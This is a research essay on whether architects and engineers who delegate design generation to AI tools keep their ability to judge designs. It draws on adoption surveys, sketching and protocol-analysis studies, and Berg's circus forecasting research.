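# Can experts still judge AI-generated designs after they stop generating designs themselves?

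## What is being asked, and why does it matter now?

Designing a building or a bridge involves generating possible designs and judging whether they are any good. For most of the history of architecture and engineering, the same people did both, often moments apart. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the generating. Chatbots propose designs in words, image generators turn a written description into a picture of a building, and generative design programs search for layouts that meet goals such as daylight or floor area. Architects and engineers who use these tools mostly still judge the designs themselves. Whether they stay good at judging designs after they stop generating them is an open question, and few researchers have measured this directly or over time.

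An architect planning a small health clinic might be asked to fit twelve consulting rooms, a waiting area and a pharmacy on a corner site. Some years ago, the architect might have spent a week drawing three or four floor plans. Now a program produces twenty in a morning, with furniture and dimensions, and the architect picks one to show the client.

Producing the twenty plans is generation, which includes drawing, modelling and calculating, as well as thinking up a design without putting anything on paper. Picking one is evaluation, or judgment, which means deciding how good a design is, what is wrong with it, or which of several to pursue. In delegated ideation, as in the clinic example, an AI system produces the candidates and a person selects, edits or approves them.

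Experts can stop generating designs to different degrees. An architect who has stopped completely only reads, compares and signs AI-generated plans. One who wonders what would happen if the stairs moved to the north wall is generating again, if only mentally, and one who redraws half the plan has hardly stopped.

### Four kinds of judgment

Choosing a plan for the clinic involves several different jobs, and a person could be good at one and poor at another.

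The simplest kind of judgment is finding an error, which means seeing that something is wrong by a standard nobody disputes. For example, the room widths on a plan might add up to 40 centimetres more than the width of the building, or a door might open across the escape stair. Researchers can score this kind of judgment easily because there is a right answer. They plant faults in a drawing and count how many of the faults people find.

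Checking feasibility means working out whether a contractor could build the design and whether it would do its job, given the site, the budget and the building code. A plan with no mistakes can still need a floor span the client cannot afford. Much of what the architect needs to know for this check (the ground conditions, local prices, how strict the fire officer is) is not on the drawing.

Suppose six plans remain. There is no answer key for ranking them by quality or by how well patients and staff are likely to receive them. Researchers have to rely on a panel of experts or on how a design fares once it is built. But panels disagree, and a plan that nobody builds has no results to judge it by.

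Experts may also need to notice that a better option is missing from the set. Twenty plans might contain no errors but all put the waiting area on the street side, when the best scheme for this site would wrap it around a courtyard. An experimenter who gives people a fixed set of designs and asks for the best one cannot observe this kind of judgment. It is also the kind closest to generation, since an architect can notice that the courtyard plan is missing only by thinking of it, at least in outline. If giving up generation harms judgment anywhere, this is a natural place to look for the harm, but it is also where measurement is hardest.

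The number of designs also affects how people judge them. Common Edge's *When the Image Looks Smarter Than the Designer*, an opinion essay from a non-profit architecture site, contrasts three schemes on a wall with fifty. People can study the differences among three, but with fifty they first have to ask which are misleading and which rest on incomplete assumptions, so more of their effort goes into ruling out bad schemes before they compare any closely.

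### Why a design is harder to check than a sum

Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 7,081 takes a while by hand. Confirming that 73 and 97 do takes half a minute and doesn't require knowing how anyone found them. Some parts of a design are also easier to check than to make. For example, anyone with the building code and a ruler can check the width of a corridor. If whole designs worked this way, an architect could hand over generation to AI with little loss.

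Unlike the multiplication problem, the clinic doesn't come with a full statement of what a right answer is. Common Edge's *How Does Architectural Knowledge Get Passed On in the AI Office?*, another opinion essay, describes three training sessions and demonstrations of AI software for early layout studies. The demonstrations went smoothly because their makers had set them up to. Real layout studies begin with incomplete lists of rooms, changing assumptions and clients who may not yet know what they need. Some clients find out what they want only when they see a plan they dislike. So the architect has to judge a plan against a standard that is partly unwritten and may change.

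Criteria also conflict. Large windows bring daylight into the consulting rooms but let passers-by look in. Shortening the nurses' walks puts noisy rooms next to quiet ones. No plan is best on every criterion. A calculation can show how much daylight is lost for a given gain in privacy, but somebody still has to decide whether the trade is worth it. When a program sorts the twenty plans by daylight, whoever chose that measure has already made part of the decision, perhaps without noticing.

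Some design faults appear only once a building is in use. Common Edge lists a detail that fails in the weather, a saving that turns into a maintenance burden, and a room that looked generous in the rendering but feels different in daily life. Such faults can surface years after the approval, when the architect may be on another job and never hear of them. A bad judgment can therefore go uncorrected, which seldom happens with a multiplication error.

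Checking an engineering design is closer to checking a sum. Given the load on a beam, the force inside it has a correct value, which an engineer can recalculate. But someone has to choose the load, and that choice can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. For example, if a clinic later fills an upstairs room with paper records, the beam will carry more than the calculation assumed.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and not using it

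Imagine that three architects each approve the plan whose door blocks the escape stair.

Three architects might miss the same problem with a door in an AI-generated plan for different reasons. The first has practised for twenty-five years and would once have seen the problem immediately, but after five years of approving AI-generated plans, she no longer does. This is skill decay, the loss of an ability through disuse. The second graduated two years ago into an office where software already drew the plans, so he never learned to see such problems. This is skill never formed, where a newcomer fails to acquire an ability because a machine now does the work that would have taught it. The third could have found the problem in a minute, but the plan looked finished and she was short of time, so she did not check. This is overreliance, accepting a tool's output when one's own check would have shown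 it to be wrong.

The clinic gets the same bad door in all three cases, but the remedies have little in common. Practice might restore the veteran's ability to spot bad designs. The graduate needs teaching he never had, and more time to check will not help him much if he does not know what to look for. The overreliant architect does need more time, or a rule that forces a real check.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher can first measure unaided performance by taking the tools away and asking each architect to find the faults in a plan. The overreliant architect does well on this test and the other two do badly. Distinguishing the veteran from the graduate requires a record of how each performed earlier, so a single test cannot show that anyone's skill has decayed.

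Worries voiced in the industry tend not to distinguish between people who can't check AI's output and people who can but don't. Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026), in *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, written for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), quote a respondent who fears that newly qualified staff are "implementing and blindly trusting" AI, which could mean either. Storey and colleagues lean towards inability, because recent entrants have the least experience with which to assess what AI produces. That is a reasonable guess, but the survey didn't test anyone's ability to check AI's output.

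An essay in Common Edge explains more fully how a skill might fail to form. In the traditional office, a senior designer explains the problem, a junior attempts it, and the senior points out what is missing, until the junior starts spotting such gaps alone. If the senior can get a usable layout directly from the software, the junior neither makes the attempt nor gets the correction. The essay cites survey figures on how many firms use AI, but none on whether juniors are learning less. It does not argue for preserving drudgery for its own sake, but an office cannot always tell in advance which dull tasks help people learn.

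### How far AI has entered practice

The Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) has surveyed its members about AI three times, and the share of practices using it rose from 41% in the 2024 report to 59% in 2025 and 74% in 2026. RIBA (2025) asked how often the respondent's practice used AI "in any way" on its current projects, and the headline figure includes every answer except "never". An office that had a chatbot tidy up one planning report therefore counts as a user, as does one that generates all its floor plans with AI.

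| How often the practice used AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| For every project | 2% | 5% |
| For most projects | 4% | 9% |
| For some projects | 15% | 21% |
| For the occasional project | 20% | 24% |
| Never | 59% | 41% |

Practices that used AI on most or all of their projects therefore made up 6% in 2024 and 14% in 2025. *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026), a notice from the Construction Industry Council (CIC), describes the rise from 59% in 2025 to 74% in 2026 as a rise in practices using AI "for most projects", which cannot be right for 2025, when the share was 14%. The lawyers Croft and Benz (2026), in *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence*, give all three percentages as use "at least occasionally", which fits RIBA's own table. They report that adoption in 2026 ranged from 63% of small practices to more than 90% of those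 with 50 or more staff.

Using AI also covers much more than delegating ideation to it. Among practices that used AI in 2025, RIBA found that 70% used it for early visualisations, 58% for writing specifications and about half for generative design, counting even rare use. Since 59% of all the practices surveyed used AI, roughly three in ten used it for generative design. The visualisation figure is ambiguous because an architect can use an image generator to illustrate a design they have already worked out or to come up with the idea, and only the second is delegated ideation. The respondents (just under 500) chose whether to take part, so people interested in AI may be overrepresented.

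American figures look far lower. Mentz and Russo (2024), in *The Architect's Journey to Specification*, a study for the American Institute of Architects (AIA), found that 8% of firms had implemented AI and another 20% were implementing it. The survey ran in June and July 2024, but people often cite its results as 2025 figures because the AIA's *New research explores perceptions and opportunities of artificial intelligence in architecture* (2025) announced them in March 2025. The survey went to a random sample of 10,000 AIA contacts, and 541 completed it. More than half of those respondents were over 50.

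Much of the gap between 8% and the British 41% probably comes from the wording, since "implemented" sets a high bar for a firm. When Mentz and Russo asked about individuals, 6% used AI regularly in their jobs and 53% had tried it. The 6% happens to match the share of British practices that used AI on most or all projects in the 2024 report. Among Americans with any experience of AI, 79% had used chatbots and 50% image generators, against 13% for design and planning tools. Image generators were most popular with the youngest, whose judgment is still forming. Of those under 35, 66% had tried one, compared with 41% of those over 50.

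Other surveys show how much the reported rate of AI use can depend on the definition. Building Design+Construction's *AI adoption surging across AE industry* (2025) cites a finding by the software company Deltek that 53% of architecture and engineering firms used AI tools, with proposals and business development among the uses. Bluebeam, another vendor, surveyed 1,000 people across architecture, engineering and construction and found that 27% used AI in their operations, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025). *Architects and engineers relying daily on AI to design cities and infrastructure*, from the engineering consultancy Arup, reports that 36% used AI every day, but respondents counted large simulations and evolutionary algorithms (programs that vary and select designs over many rounds), which engineers were running long before chatbots.

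*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, uses a national survey to track the share of American workers who answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In architecture and engineering occupations, that share rose from 30% in the third quarter of 2024 to 63% in the first quarter of 2026. The series is noisy (it fell nine points in a single quarter), and a yes may mean only help with emails, but a doubling in eighteen months is hard to explain by noise alone. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* includes the design of structural elements among its examples of use, so engineers' use of AI also extends to generating designs.

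All these surveys measure use or opinion, not how well anyone judges a design. In 2025, 95% of RIBA's respondents rejected AI as an adequate substitute for professional judgment. A year later, in CIC's survey, 61% expected AI to make it harder for people early in their careers to gain essential skills, and 17% thought AI had made their designs better.

Professional bodies are building safeguards that assume experts will still be able to judge designs. The RICS standard on AI, in force since March 2026, makes a named surveyor responsible for AI-assisted work, as Storey and colleagues explain, and RIBA wants people with the right competence to take the critical decisions. Such a rule protects the public only if the named person can find the faults. If experts can still judge designs after they stop generating them, firms can delegate ideation and keep the safeguard. Otherwise, review meetings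 and signatures will continue but become less likely to stop a bad design, and a firm might not notice until a building fails in use. Most of today's senior reviewers learned their trade before these tools existed, but the people who will review designs in the 2040s are starting work now, when the tools are already available.

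## How does generating designs train the eye that judges them?

The philosopher Donald Schön described designing as a conversation between a designer and a drawing. The designer draws something, looks at what it implies, revises it and looks again. If he was right, architects judge a plan the whole time they are drawing it, and an office that hands the drawing to AI also gives up many small judgments. It is harder to establish that making those judgments makes someone a good judge. Most of the evidence comes from recordings of a few people at work, which mostly concern how they produce designs and show their judgment only in passing.

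### One change to a school plan

*Kinds of Seeing in Designing* (Schön and Wiggins, 1992) illustrates the cycle with a first-year architecture student known as Petra, whose design review a researcher observed in the 1970s. Petra was designing a school for six grades and had drawn six separate classrooms. She looked at them and decided they were "too small in scale to do much with", so she redrew them as three L-shapes with two classrooms in each. She looked again and judged that she had fixed the problem.

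Then she noticed effects she had not planned. Each L now held two neighbouring grades, which suited her ideas about teaching. Together the classrooms made something like a home base for the children, and the new shapes created two kinds of outdoor space she could imagine using.

Schön and Wiggins call a change like this a move, and the cycle "seeing-moving-seeing". They treat each move as a small experiment because it can fail. Petra might have drawn the L-shapes and found them no better. A move succeeds when it has the effect the designer intended and she also likes its side effects. So Petra judged her plan at least three times during one move. She found the classrooms too small, checked that the L-shapes were an improvement, and decided she liked the side effects. Schön and Wiggins argue that without these judgments, her designing would have no direction, since she could not set herself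 a problem or tell when she had solved it.

Schön and Wiggins give two reasons why she didn't think of the side effects beforehand. First, she was thinking about scale, and until she saw the drawing she was not aware of everything else the change would affect. Second, even a designer who was aware of it all could not hold every consequence in mind at once, because a change made to improve appearance can alter how people move about, how teachers group their classes and which outdoor spaces anyone will use. Drawing lets a designer notice these effects a few at a time. Schön writes more generally in *The design process* that few moves have only the consequences the designer intended.

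Petra knew the L-shapes were better than six separate rooms because she had drawn both. If somebody had handed her the finished L-shaped plan, she might well have noticed the home base, but a person approving a finished plan can't compare it with the rejected version to see what the layout is good for. The architect in the clinic example can make some comparisons among her twenty AI-generated plans. But any two of those plans may differ in several ways at once, so she can't always tell which difference makes one better.

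Petra's teacher, whom Schön and Wiggins call Quist, reviewed her plan partly by laying tracing paper over it and drawing. As he drew, he noticed that some of the spaces could become nooks, and he gave this as a further reason for a change he had made for a different purpose. An experienced reviewer at a traditional design review may therefore spend much of the time generating designs. If reviewers of AI-generated plans only read and approve them, they are doing less than Quist did.

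Quist also raised matters that Petra had not mentioned, such as cost, construction technology and how people would move through the building. Schön and Wiggins suggest that he could imagine how one move would affect several of these at once, and that Petra would get better at this by finishing her project. She would have learned what L-shaped classrooms tend to do, and could start her next school with that knowledge. This claim, that generating designs trains judgment, is the least supported part of their account. They offer it as speculation, write that "we know very little" about how designers develop new ways of seeing, and base the whole analysis on a few sentences from one student. Malinin's later critique, *Situated Design-Thinking in Architectural Practice*, compares Schön's ideas with research on the mind and brain and concludes that he never gave architectural practice the scientific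 credibility he had promised.

### What architects notice in their own sketches

Psychologists have since looked for Schön's cycle in larger sets of recordings. They usually use protocol analysis, in which people think aloud while they work and researchers categorize their words and actions. Because talking can interfere with looking, Masaki Suwa and Barbara Tversky instead filmed novice and experienced architects designing a museum, then showed each architect the film afterward and asked for a comment on every pencil stroke (*External Representations Contribute to the Dynamic Construction of Ideas*, 2002).

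Architects tended to get new ideas immediately after noticing something unintended in their sketches, such as a relation between two shapes that was there only because each shape had to be drawn somewhere. The new ideas then led them to notice more. Petra's home base fits this pattern. The architects could not predict what they would notice, so it is hard to see how they could have got the same ideas from a list of requirements alone.

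In *The Roles of Sketches in Early Conceptual Design Processes*, Suwa, Gero and Purcell (1998) analysed one of these recordings action by action, dividing the architect's commentary into 250 segments. He had practised for more than twenty years, and he filled seven sheets in 45 minutes. About ten minutes in, he had drawn a rectangle for a car park of 80,000 square feet. He reread his note that the museum needed 40,000, realised that the building should be half the size of the car park, and drew a rectangle for it by cutting the first one in half. The new rectangle was long and thin, which gave him a long, thin museum to consider.

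On his first two sheets, this architect mostly drew and looked. Thoughts about function, meaning what a space would be for or how people would see and use it, became frequent only from the third sheet onwards. An architect who receives a finished plan skips the early sheets. Perhaps thoughts about function come just as readily to someone reading a plan, or perhaps working through the early sheets prepares a designer to have them. A recording of one architect can't show which is true. Suwa and colleagues also limited this analysis to drawing, perceiving and thinking about function, leaving out their category for judging how a design looked.

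According to Tversky, novices looking at their own museum sketches noticed sharp angles and patterns, which are visible on the page. Experienced architects more often noticed how the light would change, where visitors would walk and what they would see from a given spot. To do this, the architects often had to imagine standing inside a museum they had drawn from above. This is close to judging a design, since a reviewer who can't picture the queue at the clinic's pharmacy won't notice that it blocks the front door. But the architects were reading sketches they had just made, and nobody checked whether their inferences were right.

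Suwa and Tversky proposed that a skill they call constructive perception underlies this kind of noticing. People with this skill are aware of how their way of looking at a drawing determines what they see in it, so they can deliberately look at it differently. For example, someone who sees a duck in an ambiguous picture might try treating the beak as ears to find another interpretation. People without the skill tend to get stuck on their first interpretation, a problem known as fixation.

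To measure the skill, Suwa and Tversky counted how many interpretations people could produce for ambiguous line drawings. In a 2001 study, they tested 10 professional designers, 10 design students, 11 people in unrelated professions and 22 students of other subjects. The professionals produced the most interpretations, as one would expect if years of designing train the eye.

The result did not hold up when Suwa and Tversky (2003), in *Constructive Perception*, tested another 48 people: 14 professional designers, 12 design students, 7 office workers and 15 cognitive science students. Everyone had four minutes for each of four drawings. The professionals averaged 48.6 interpretations, the design students 49.2 and the cognitive science students 29.0. Both design groups clearly beat the cognitive science students, but the professionals had no visible advantage over the design students despite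 their years of practice. The office workers also did much better than their counterparts in the earlier study.

Suwa and Tversky suggest that the samples may have been too small to give stable results, or that people who are already good at reinterpreting drawings may be drawn to design, in which case the skill would come before the training. They gave everyone three other tests to find out what the skill consists of. People who were better at finding simple shapes hidden in complicated ones produced somewhat more interpretations (a correlation of 0.25), as did people who were better at finding a word linked to two unrelated words (0.36). Skill at rotating objects in the mind, a standard test of spatial ability, was almost unrelated to the number of interpretations (0.07).

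These experiments measure how many interpretations a person can produce from a scribble, and the experimenters did not ask which ones were any good. The skill may help someone notice that a better option is missing from a set of plans, since that also requires imagining something that isn't drawn. It has no obvious bearing on whether they would notice a door that blocks the escape stair.

### Explanations that sound right

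A Finnish study comes closer to judgment, because participants had to make sense of things they had not designed. *Errors and functional reasons in architectural design*, an unfinished and undated manuscript by Saariluoma and Maarttola, compared six novices, three architecture students and three expert architects. Each person said whatever came to mind while looking at eight pictures from architecture and engineering, including a vault under construction, a sash window, a flat roof cut open to show its layers and a Gothic cathedral. Some of the pictures were deliberately hard to make out.

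Saariluoma and Maarttola paid most attention to explanations of what a part was for. Some were correct. Others, which they call pseudo-functional reasons, had the right form but were wrong, as when someone confidently says that a decorative post holds up the roof.

| Average per person | Novices (6) | Students (3) | Experts (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects named correctly, out of eight | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
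| Comments | 225 | 198 | 103 |
| Correct explanations of function | 28.8 | 39.0 | 28.7 |
| Wrong explanations of function | 13.3 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong explanations as a share of comments | 5.92% | 3.88% | 0.65% |

The experts made fewer than half as many comments as the novices, but gave about as many correct explanations and almost no wrong ones. A reviewer who misunderstands what a part is for will probably misjudge the effect of moving it, so this understanding seems to be part of good judgment. But the groups were tiny. The experts' 0.65% amounts to two wrong explanations among three people, and the spread in the figures implies that one person gave both. Only the difference between experts and novices was statistically significant. Explaining a sash window is also a different task from deciding whether it is the right window.

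In a second task, three new people in each group designed dream houses while thinking aloud. Saariluoma and Maarttola counted a reason as pseudo-functional if it led the design towards something that the final plan did not contain. As with the pictures, such reasons were less common among people with more expertise, making up 5.01% of the novices' comments, 2.71% of the students' and 1.09% of the experts'.

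Afterwards the researchers asked the designers why they had made particular choices. The novices could state a reason in 81% of their answers, the students in 39% and the experts in only 25%. Yet the experts' sketches best met the goals they had mentioned while drawing. The experts met about 66 goals for every one they missed, compared with 21 for the students and 7 for the novices.

Schön and Wiggins had observed, in discussing Petra, that a designer can recognise that something doesn't fit without being able to state the rule it breaks. If much of an expert's judgment works like this, a firm can't preserve it by having senior staff write down their criteria for others to apply to AI-generated plans, because the list would leave out much of what they look for. The experts must have learned to notice these things without a list, and making designs is an obvious candidate for how.

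### Designing in a blindfold

Most of these researchers took it for granted that sketching was central to design thinking. Tversky wrote in *What Does Drawing Reveal about Thinking?* (1999) that "design without drawing seems inconceivable." A sketch spares designers from remembering everything, and they can inspect it for things they never planned. If designers develop judgment by looking at their own drawings, then taking the drawings away should weaken that judgment.

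For *Reasoning with Internal and External Representations*, Bilda and Gero (2006) had six award-winning architects, each with more than 15 years of practice, design houses with and without sketching. In one session, each architect studied a site, memorised a brief, and spent 45 minutes designing a house blindfolded while thinking aloud. The architect then removed the blindfold and drew the design as fast as possible, without changing it. In another session, at least a month before or after, the same architect designed a house for the same site with pencil and tracing paper.

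Three senior architects graded the drawings out of 10, unaware that half the designs came from people who could not see.

| Average grade | Blindfolded | Sketching |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Meeting the brief | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Practicality | 6.8 | 5.6 |

Bilda and Gero found no significant difference in overall quality between the blindfolded and sketched designs, though the blindfolded designs did slightly better on two of the three criteria. The architects also seemed to judge their ideas about as often in both conditions. Evaluative actions, such as questioning a conflict in the layout or commenting on its form, made up 15.3% of the coded actions in the blindfolded sessions and 14.7% in the sketching sessions. The only difference common to all six architects was that they recalled more when blindfolded, including requirements from the brief and knowledge of earlier cases.

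The averages hide opposite changes in individual architects. One architect's evaluative share fell from 20.6% when sketching to 14.0% when blindfolded, while another's rose from 12.2% to 18.6%. The percentages also measure only how often people judged, not how well. And they don't fully separate judging from generating, because the evaluative category included coming up with a solution to a conflict, which is generation by any ordinary definition.

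The comparison has problems too. The blindfolded session always used a brief for a painter and a dancer, and the sketching session always used one for a couple with five children. The family house may have been harder to fit on the site, which would lower the sketching grades. The order of the sessions also seems to have mattered, since all six architects scored higher for innovation in their second session, when they already knew the site.

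Order had an even larger effect on how the architects felt about the blindfold. The three who wore it in their first session were frustrated. Two of them said they could not hold the whole layout in mind, and the group's shared view was that on paper they would have seen the problem quickly and tried a different approach. The three who had already sketched a house for that site were more satisfied, and two of them said that working without drawing made the solution clearer. But these are impressions, and the first group's frustration did not match their grades. All three got higher marks for practicality when blindfolded than when sketching, and none got a lower mark for meeting the brief.

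Bilda, Gero and Purcell (2006), in *To sketch or not to sketch?*, also measured how the architects' ideas connected to one another and again found no significant difference. They concluded that expert architects do not need to sketch early in the design process. But with only six architects, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance, and Bilda and Gero called for a larger sample before generalising.

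A later analysis, Bilda and Gero's *The impact of working memory limitations on the design process during conceptualization* (2007), tracked the activity of six expert architects through each session. After about 20 minutes, all six showed less overall and perceptual activity when blindfolded than when sketching. In the second half of the blindfolded sessions, the links between their ideas also didn't reach as far. Bilda and Gero attribute this to overloaded working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, but they also consider that the architects may have begun to run out of ideas. If memory is the reason, a reviewer who tries to rework a large building mentally may manage the first few changes and then lose track of what they affect.

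### Still designing without the pencil

The architects in the blindfold studies couldn't sketch, but they still invented a house, moved its rooms around, and found and resolved conflicts in their heads. An architect who only picks among AI-generated plans gives up that inventing, so the studies don't show that experts can delegate ideation to AI without losing anything. To test that case directly, Bilda and Gero would have needed a third session in which the architects judged houses designed by somebody else, without drawing or imagining one themselves.

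The results count against one version of the worry, that architects will stop judging well because they have stopped drawing. Their judgment seems to depend on whether they still think up alternatives, at least for experts over half an hour or so. A senior architect reviewing the AI's clinic plan on a screen could still do that by imagining the waiting area in the courtyard and working out how the corridors would change. But her job doesn't require it, and with twenty plausible plans to review before lunch, she may not bother.

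Nor can the blindfold studies say much about beginners. All six architects had been designing for more than 15 years. Bilda and Gero discuss whether such people resemble chess masters, who can play without seeing the board because long experience has taught them to recognise whole groups of pieces at once. They have doubts, since every design problem has to be interpreted afresh, and they leave the question open. If the comparison holds even in part, the architects could design blindfolded because of all the designing they had done with their eyes open. Someone who had never developed that store of experience might sit behind the blindfold with nothing to work on. (The comparison in these experiments was also between a pencil and nothing at all, so they leave open how design software compares with either.)

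### What else the experts had

Saariluoma and Maarttola's experts made fewer mistakes than their novices. But experts and novices differ in many ways besides how much they have designed, so this result doesn't show that generating designs made the difference.

The experts could have learned what the layers of a flat roof are for in any of several ways. They had studied construction and architectural history, and they had looked closely at many buildings by other people. Teachers, clients, contractors and building inspectors had told them for years what was wrong with their work. They had also walked through buildings they had drawn and found out which rooms were too dark. Some of these experiences would teach the purpose of the layers even to someone who had never designed a roof.

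Selection is another explanation. People who find design easy are more likely to study it and stay in the profession, and award winners are an even more select group. A good eye might also get a young architect more design work, in which case judgment would lead to generation rather than the reverse. Suwa and Tversky's design students matched professionals with years of practice, which suggests that comparing groups can reveal little about where a skill came from.

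Petra's case shows how hard it is to separate the effects of drawing from those of criticism, even within a single afternoon. She drew a plan, and then Quist drew over it and talked about cost and circulation. If she judged the next school better, it could be because she had drawn the L-shapes or because an expert had shown her what she had missed. In a design studio, drawing and criticism nearly always come together. Her attempt may have mattered mainly because it gave Quist something to criticise, or it may have allowed her to understand the criticism.

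To separate these, researchers would have to randomly assign half of a group of students to design buildings for a year and the other half to criticise other people's designs, with the same teachers and the same visits to finished buildings. At the end, all the students would look for faults in plans they had never seen. None of the studies above did anything like this. They compared people who already differed, or the same people with and without a pencil, so they can neither show nor rule out that generating designs caused the experts' judgment.

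### Remembering what one has made

In psychology experiments with random assignment, though not with architects, people tend to remember something better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. In a typical experiment, some people read word pairs such as "hot" and "cold", while others see "hot" followed by "c" and have to supply the rest. On a later test, the people who supplied the words usually remember more of them. Psychologists call this the generation effect and have replicated it many times with different materials.

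Generating designs might help a designer judge them later because she remembers what she worked out. An architect who has worked out where to put a staircase remembers that moving it two metres meant losing a consulting room. When the client asks a month later to enlarge the pharmacy, she knows what else in the plan that would affect. If she had only approved the plan, she might have to work this out, or might not realise that the change affected anything else. Schön and Wiggins describe Quist as someone who may see new projects as variations on old ones stored in his memory. If people remember their own designs better than designs they have merely looked at, years of generating designs would give an architect more to compare a new plan against.

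The memory experiments, however, mostly ask people to recall or recognise material with a known answer, whereas a reviewer has to assess a plan that is new to her. Remembering her own work well could even make her judgment worse. An architect who has put the waiting area on the street side in a dozen clinics may think the courtyard scheme is wrong only because it is unfamiliar, which is another case of fixation, this time in a reviewer. Studies comparing how well creators and managers judge other people's ideas are more direct evidence on this question than any memory test.

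A study could test the link by having architects design some clinics and only approve others, then, some weeks later, look for faults in plans none of them had seen. The generation effect is a reason to expect that they would remember the clinics they designed better than the ones they approved, but it isn't by itself a reason to expect that designing those clinics would help them find faults in the new plans.

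## Do people who generate ideas judge other people's ideas better?

In the circus industry, performers create new acts and managers decide which ones go into a show, much as people in an office might judge plans drawn entirely by AI. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, used this division to study creative forecasting, or predicting how well a new idea will succeed with its audience. Working performers judged other people's novel acts better than managers did, even though most of the managers had once created acts themselves. Unlike the sketching studies, this one measured judgment directly, by comparing each prediction with how an audience responded.

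### Predicting which acts would succeed

Berg collected more than 150 videos of circus acts with help from a former creative director of Cirque du Soleil and a veteran circus artist, according to Lee's (2016) article for Stanford's business school. The forecasters included 339 circus professionals and 150 people from outside the circus. Of the professionals, 177 created acts, 120 were managers and 42 did both, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*. Each forecaster watched 10 acts, chosen at random from 100, and predicted what percentage of the public would like each one, share it and go to see it.

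Then 13,248 members of the public each watched one act. They rated how much they enjoyed it, and could also share the video and give the performers part of a small cash bonus. Berg could therefore compare each prediction with how the audience responded, a check that researchers rarely have for floor plans.

Performers predicted the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers or outsiders did. People who did both jobs fell in between. Managers did no better than outsiders overall and did worse on one measure, according to *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by the editor of the journal that published the study. This comparison may be unfair to managers, because the outsiders probably shared many of the tastes of the audience whose reaction they were predicting. The gap between performers and managers was statistically significant, so chance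 alone is unlikely to explain it, but that doesn't mean the gap was large.

Much of the performers' advantage over managers came from judging the more unusual acts. Buchanan's *How Incredibly Creative People Come Up With Breakthrough Ideas* describes an act in which a man spinning in a large metal ring gradually turns into a werewolf. Performers and audiences loved it, but managers were less impressed. Some unusual acts flopped, but others were among the biggest successes, and managers tended to underrate them in favour of conventional ones.

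Performers lost this advantage when they judged their own acts, which they overestimated. Grant (2017), Berg's doctoral adviser, writes in *Six Ways to be an 'Original'* that they ranked their own acts an average of two places too high out of ten. Managers judged those acts more accurately than the performers did, Berg told Abrahams (2021) in a podcast interview.

The performers' advantage over managers also weakened if their own poor ideas had succeeded with the public, according to the abstract published in *Funded Phd Research* by Wharton's Baker Retailing Center. Perhaps they had learned from that success to trust the wrong signs. An architect could likewise learn the wrong lesson from a clinic that wins an award before anyone discovers that the waiting room overheats.

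### Why former performers judged worse

Berg told Lee that one might expect successful creators to keep their good taste after being promoted to manager, but that the role may undermine it. Of the people in his study, the managers are most like a veteran architect who used to design and now only approves AI-generated plans. At least three things could explain why they did worse than working performers.

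The managers may have become worse at judging new acts after they stopped performing, because the skill needs regular practice or because circus art had changed. This would fit the middling results of people with both jobs, who had kept some practice. But Berg had no forecasts from the managers' performing days to compare with their later ones.

Selection could produce the same results without anyone losing any ability to judge ideas. Circuses may promote performers with conventional tastes, or performers with less feeling for new work may be more willing to give up performing. The people who kept both jobs may have been better judges to begin with. Likewise, architects who stop designing when they become partners may already have differed from those who insist on keeping a project of their own.

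Berg himself favours the explanation that performers' mindset changes when they become managers. Creators begin an act with divergent thinking, searching for new combinations that might be worth something. They then use convergent thinking, narrowing the options using past knowledge and experience. A manager who receives a finished act goes straight to convergent thinking. If this is right, the former performers could still have seen what was good about the werewolf, but their job no longer led them to look for it.

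Grant suggests that managers are cautious because backing a flop may damage their careers, while nobody finds out about a hit they turned down. A forecast made for a researcher carries little of that risk, so the caution would have to be a habit they bring from work.

The best way to help the veteran architect depends on which explanation is right. If her expertise has faded, she may need months of designing to get it back. If architects like her were never good at judging novel plans, going back to design may not help much. If she is only in the wrong mindset, a few minutes of inventing plans before each review might be enough.

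### Becoming a creator for a few minutes

Berg tested the mindset explanation in a laboratory experiment, which Lee also describes. He randomly assigned people to be "creators", who thought up new products, or "managers", who described criteria for evaluating new products. Everyone then ranked the same four product ideas by how well they would do with consumers. Berg already knew the right order from testing the products on consumers. The best idea was also highly novel, and creators were significantly more likely than managers to rank it first.

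Selection into management cannot explain this result, because Berg assigned the roles at random. Lost expertise cannot explain it either, because one session is too short to lose it. So what people do just before they judge is enough to produce a gap like the one in the circus, but this doesn't prove that it produced the circus gap. The circus managers could have been in the wrong mindset and also have lost some expertise.

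Grant told an audience at Stanford that five minutes of brainstorming made managers just as good as peers at judging new ideas. Lee describes the participants as people with randomly assigned roles, and Quartz's *Google’s early failure to sell itself* identifies them as students playing managers, so they had no faded expertise to restore. To test the idea directly, researchers could ask real circus managers to invent acts for five minutes before making their forecasts. Forecasting as well as the performers would be strong evidence that the managers had lost no expertise and would make mindset the likely cause of the original gap, while a remaining gap would make lost expertise or selection more plausible.

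It is also unclear whether generating ideas improved the creators' judgment in the laboratory or writing criteria worsened the managers'. In Next Big Idea Club's *Why Your Most Creative Ideas Get Shot Down*, the researcher Jennifer Mueller says that simply giving someone a manager's role can lead them to think a good idea is one with good metrics, which creative ideas tend to lack. If the criteria did the harm, the clinic's architect could avoid it by looking at the plans before her checklist, without designing anything.

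In an earlier abstract, Berg called the laboratory result causal evidence that divergent thinking gives creators their advantage. In the published abstract, Berg wrote more cautiously that the advantage "may be tied to" the creator's mix of divergent and convergent thinking.

The best product was also highly novel, so anyone who favoured novelty would have done well. Generating ideas may make people more discerning, or it may only make them more receptive to novel ideas, which would have led them to the wrong product if the novel one had been poor. The circus study is better evidence of discernment because its novel acts included failures, although the performers' best-documented strength was again in recognising novel acts that succeeded.

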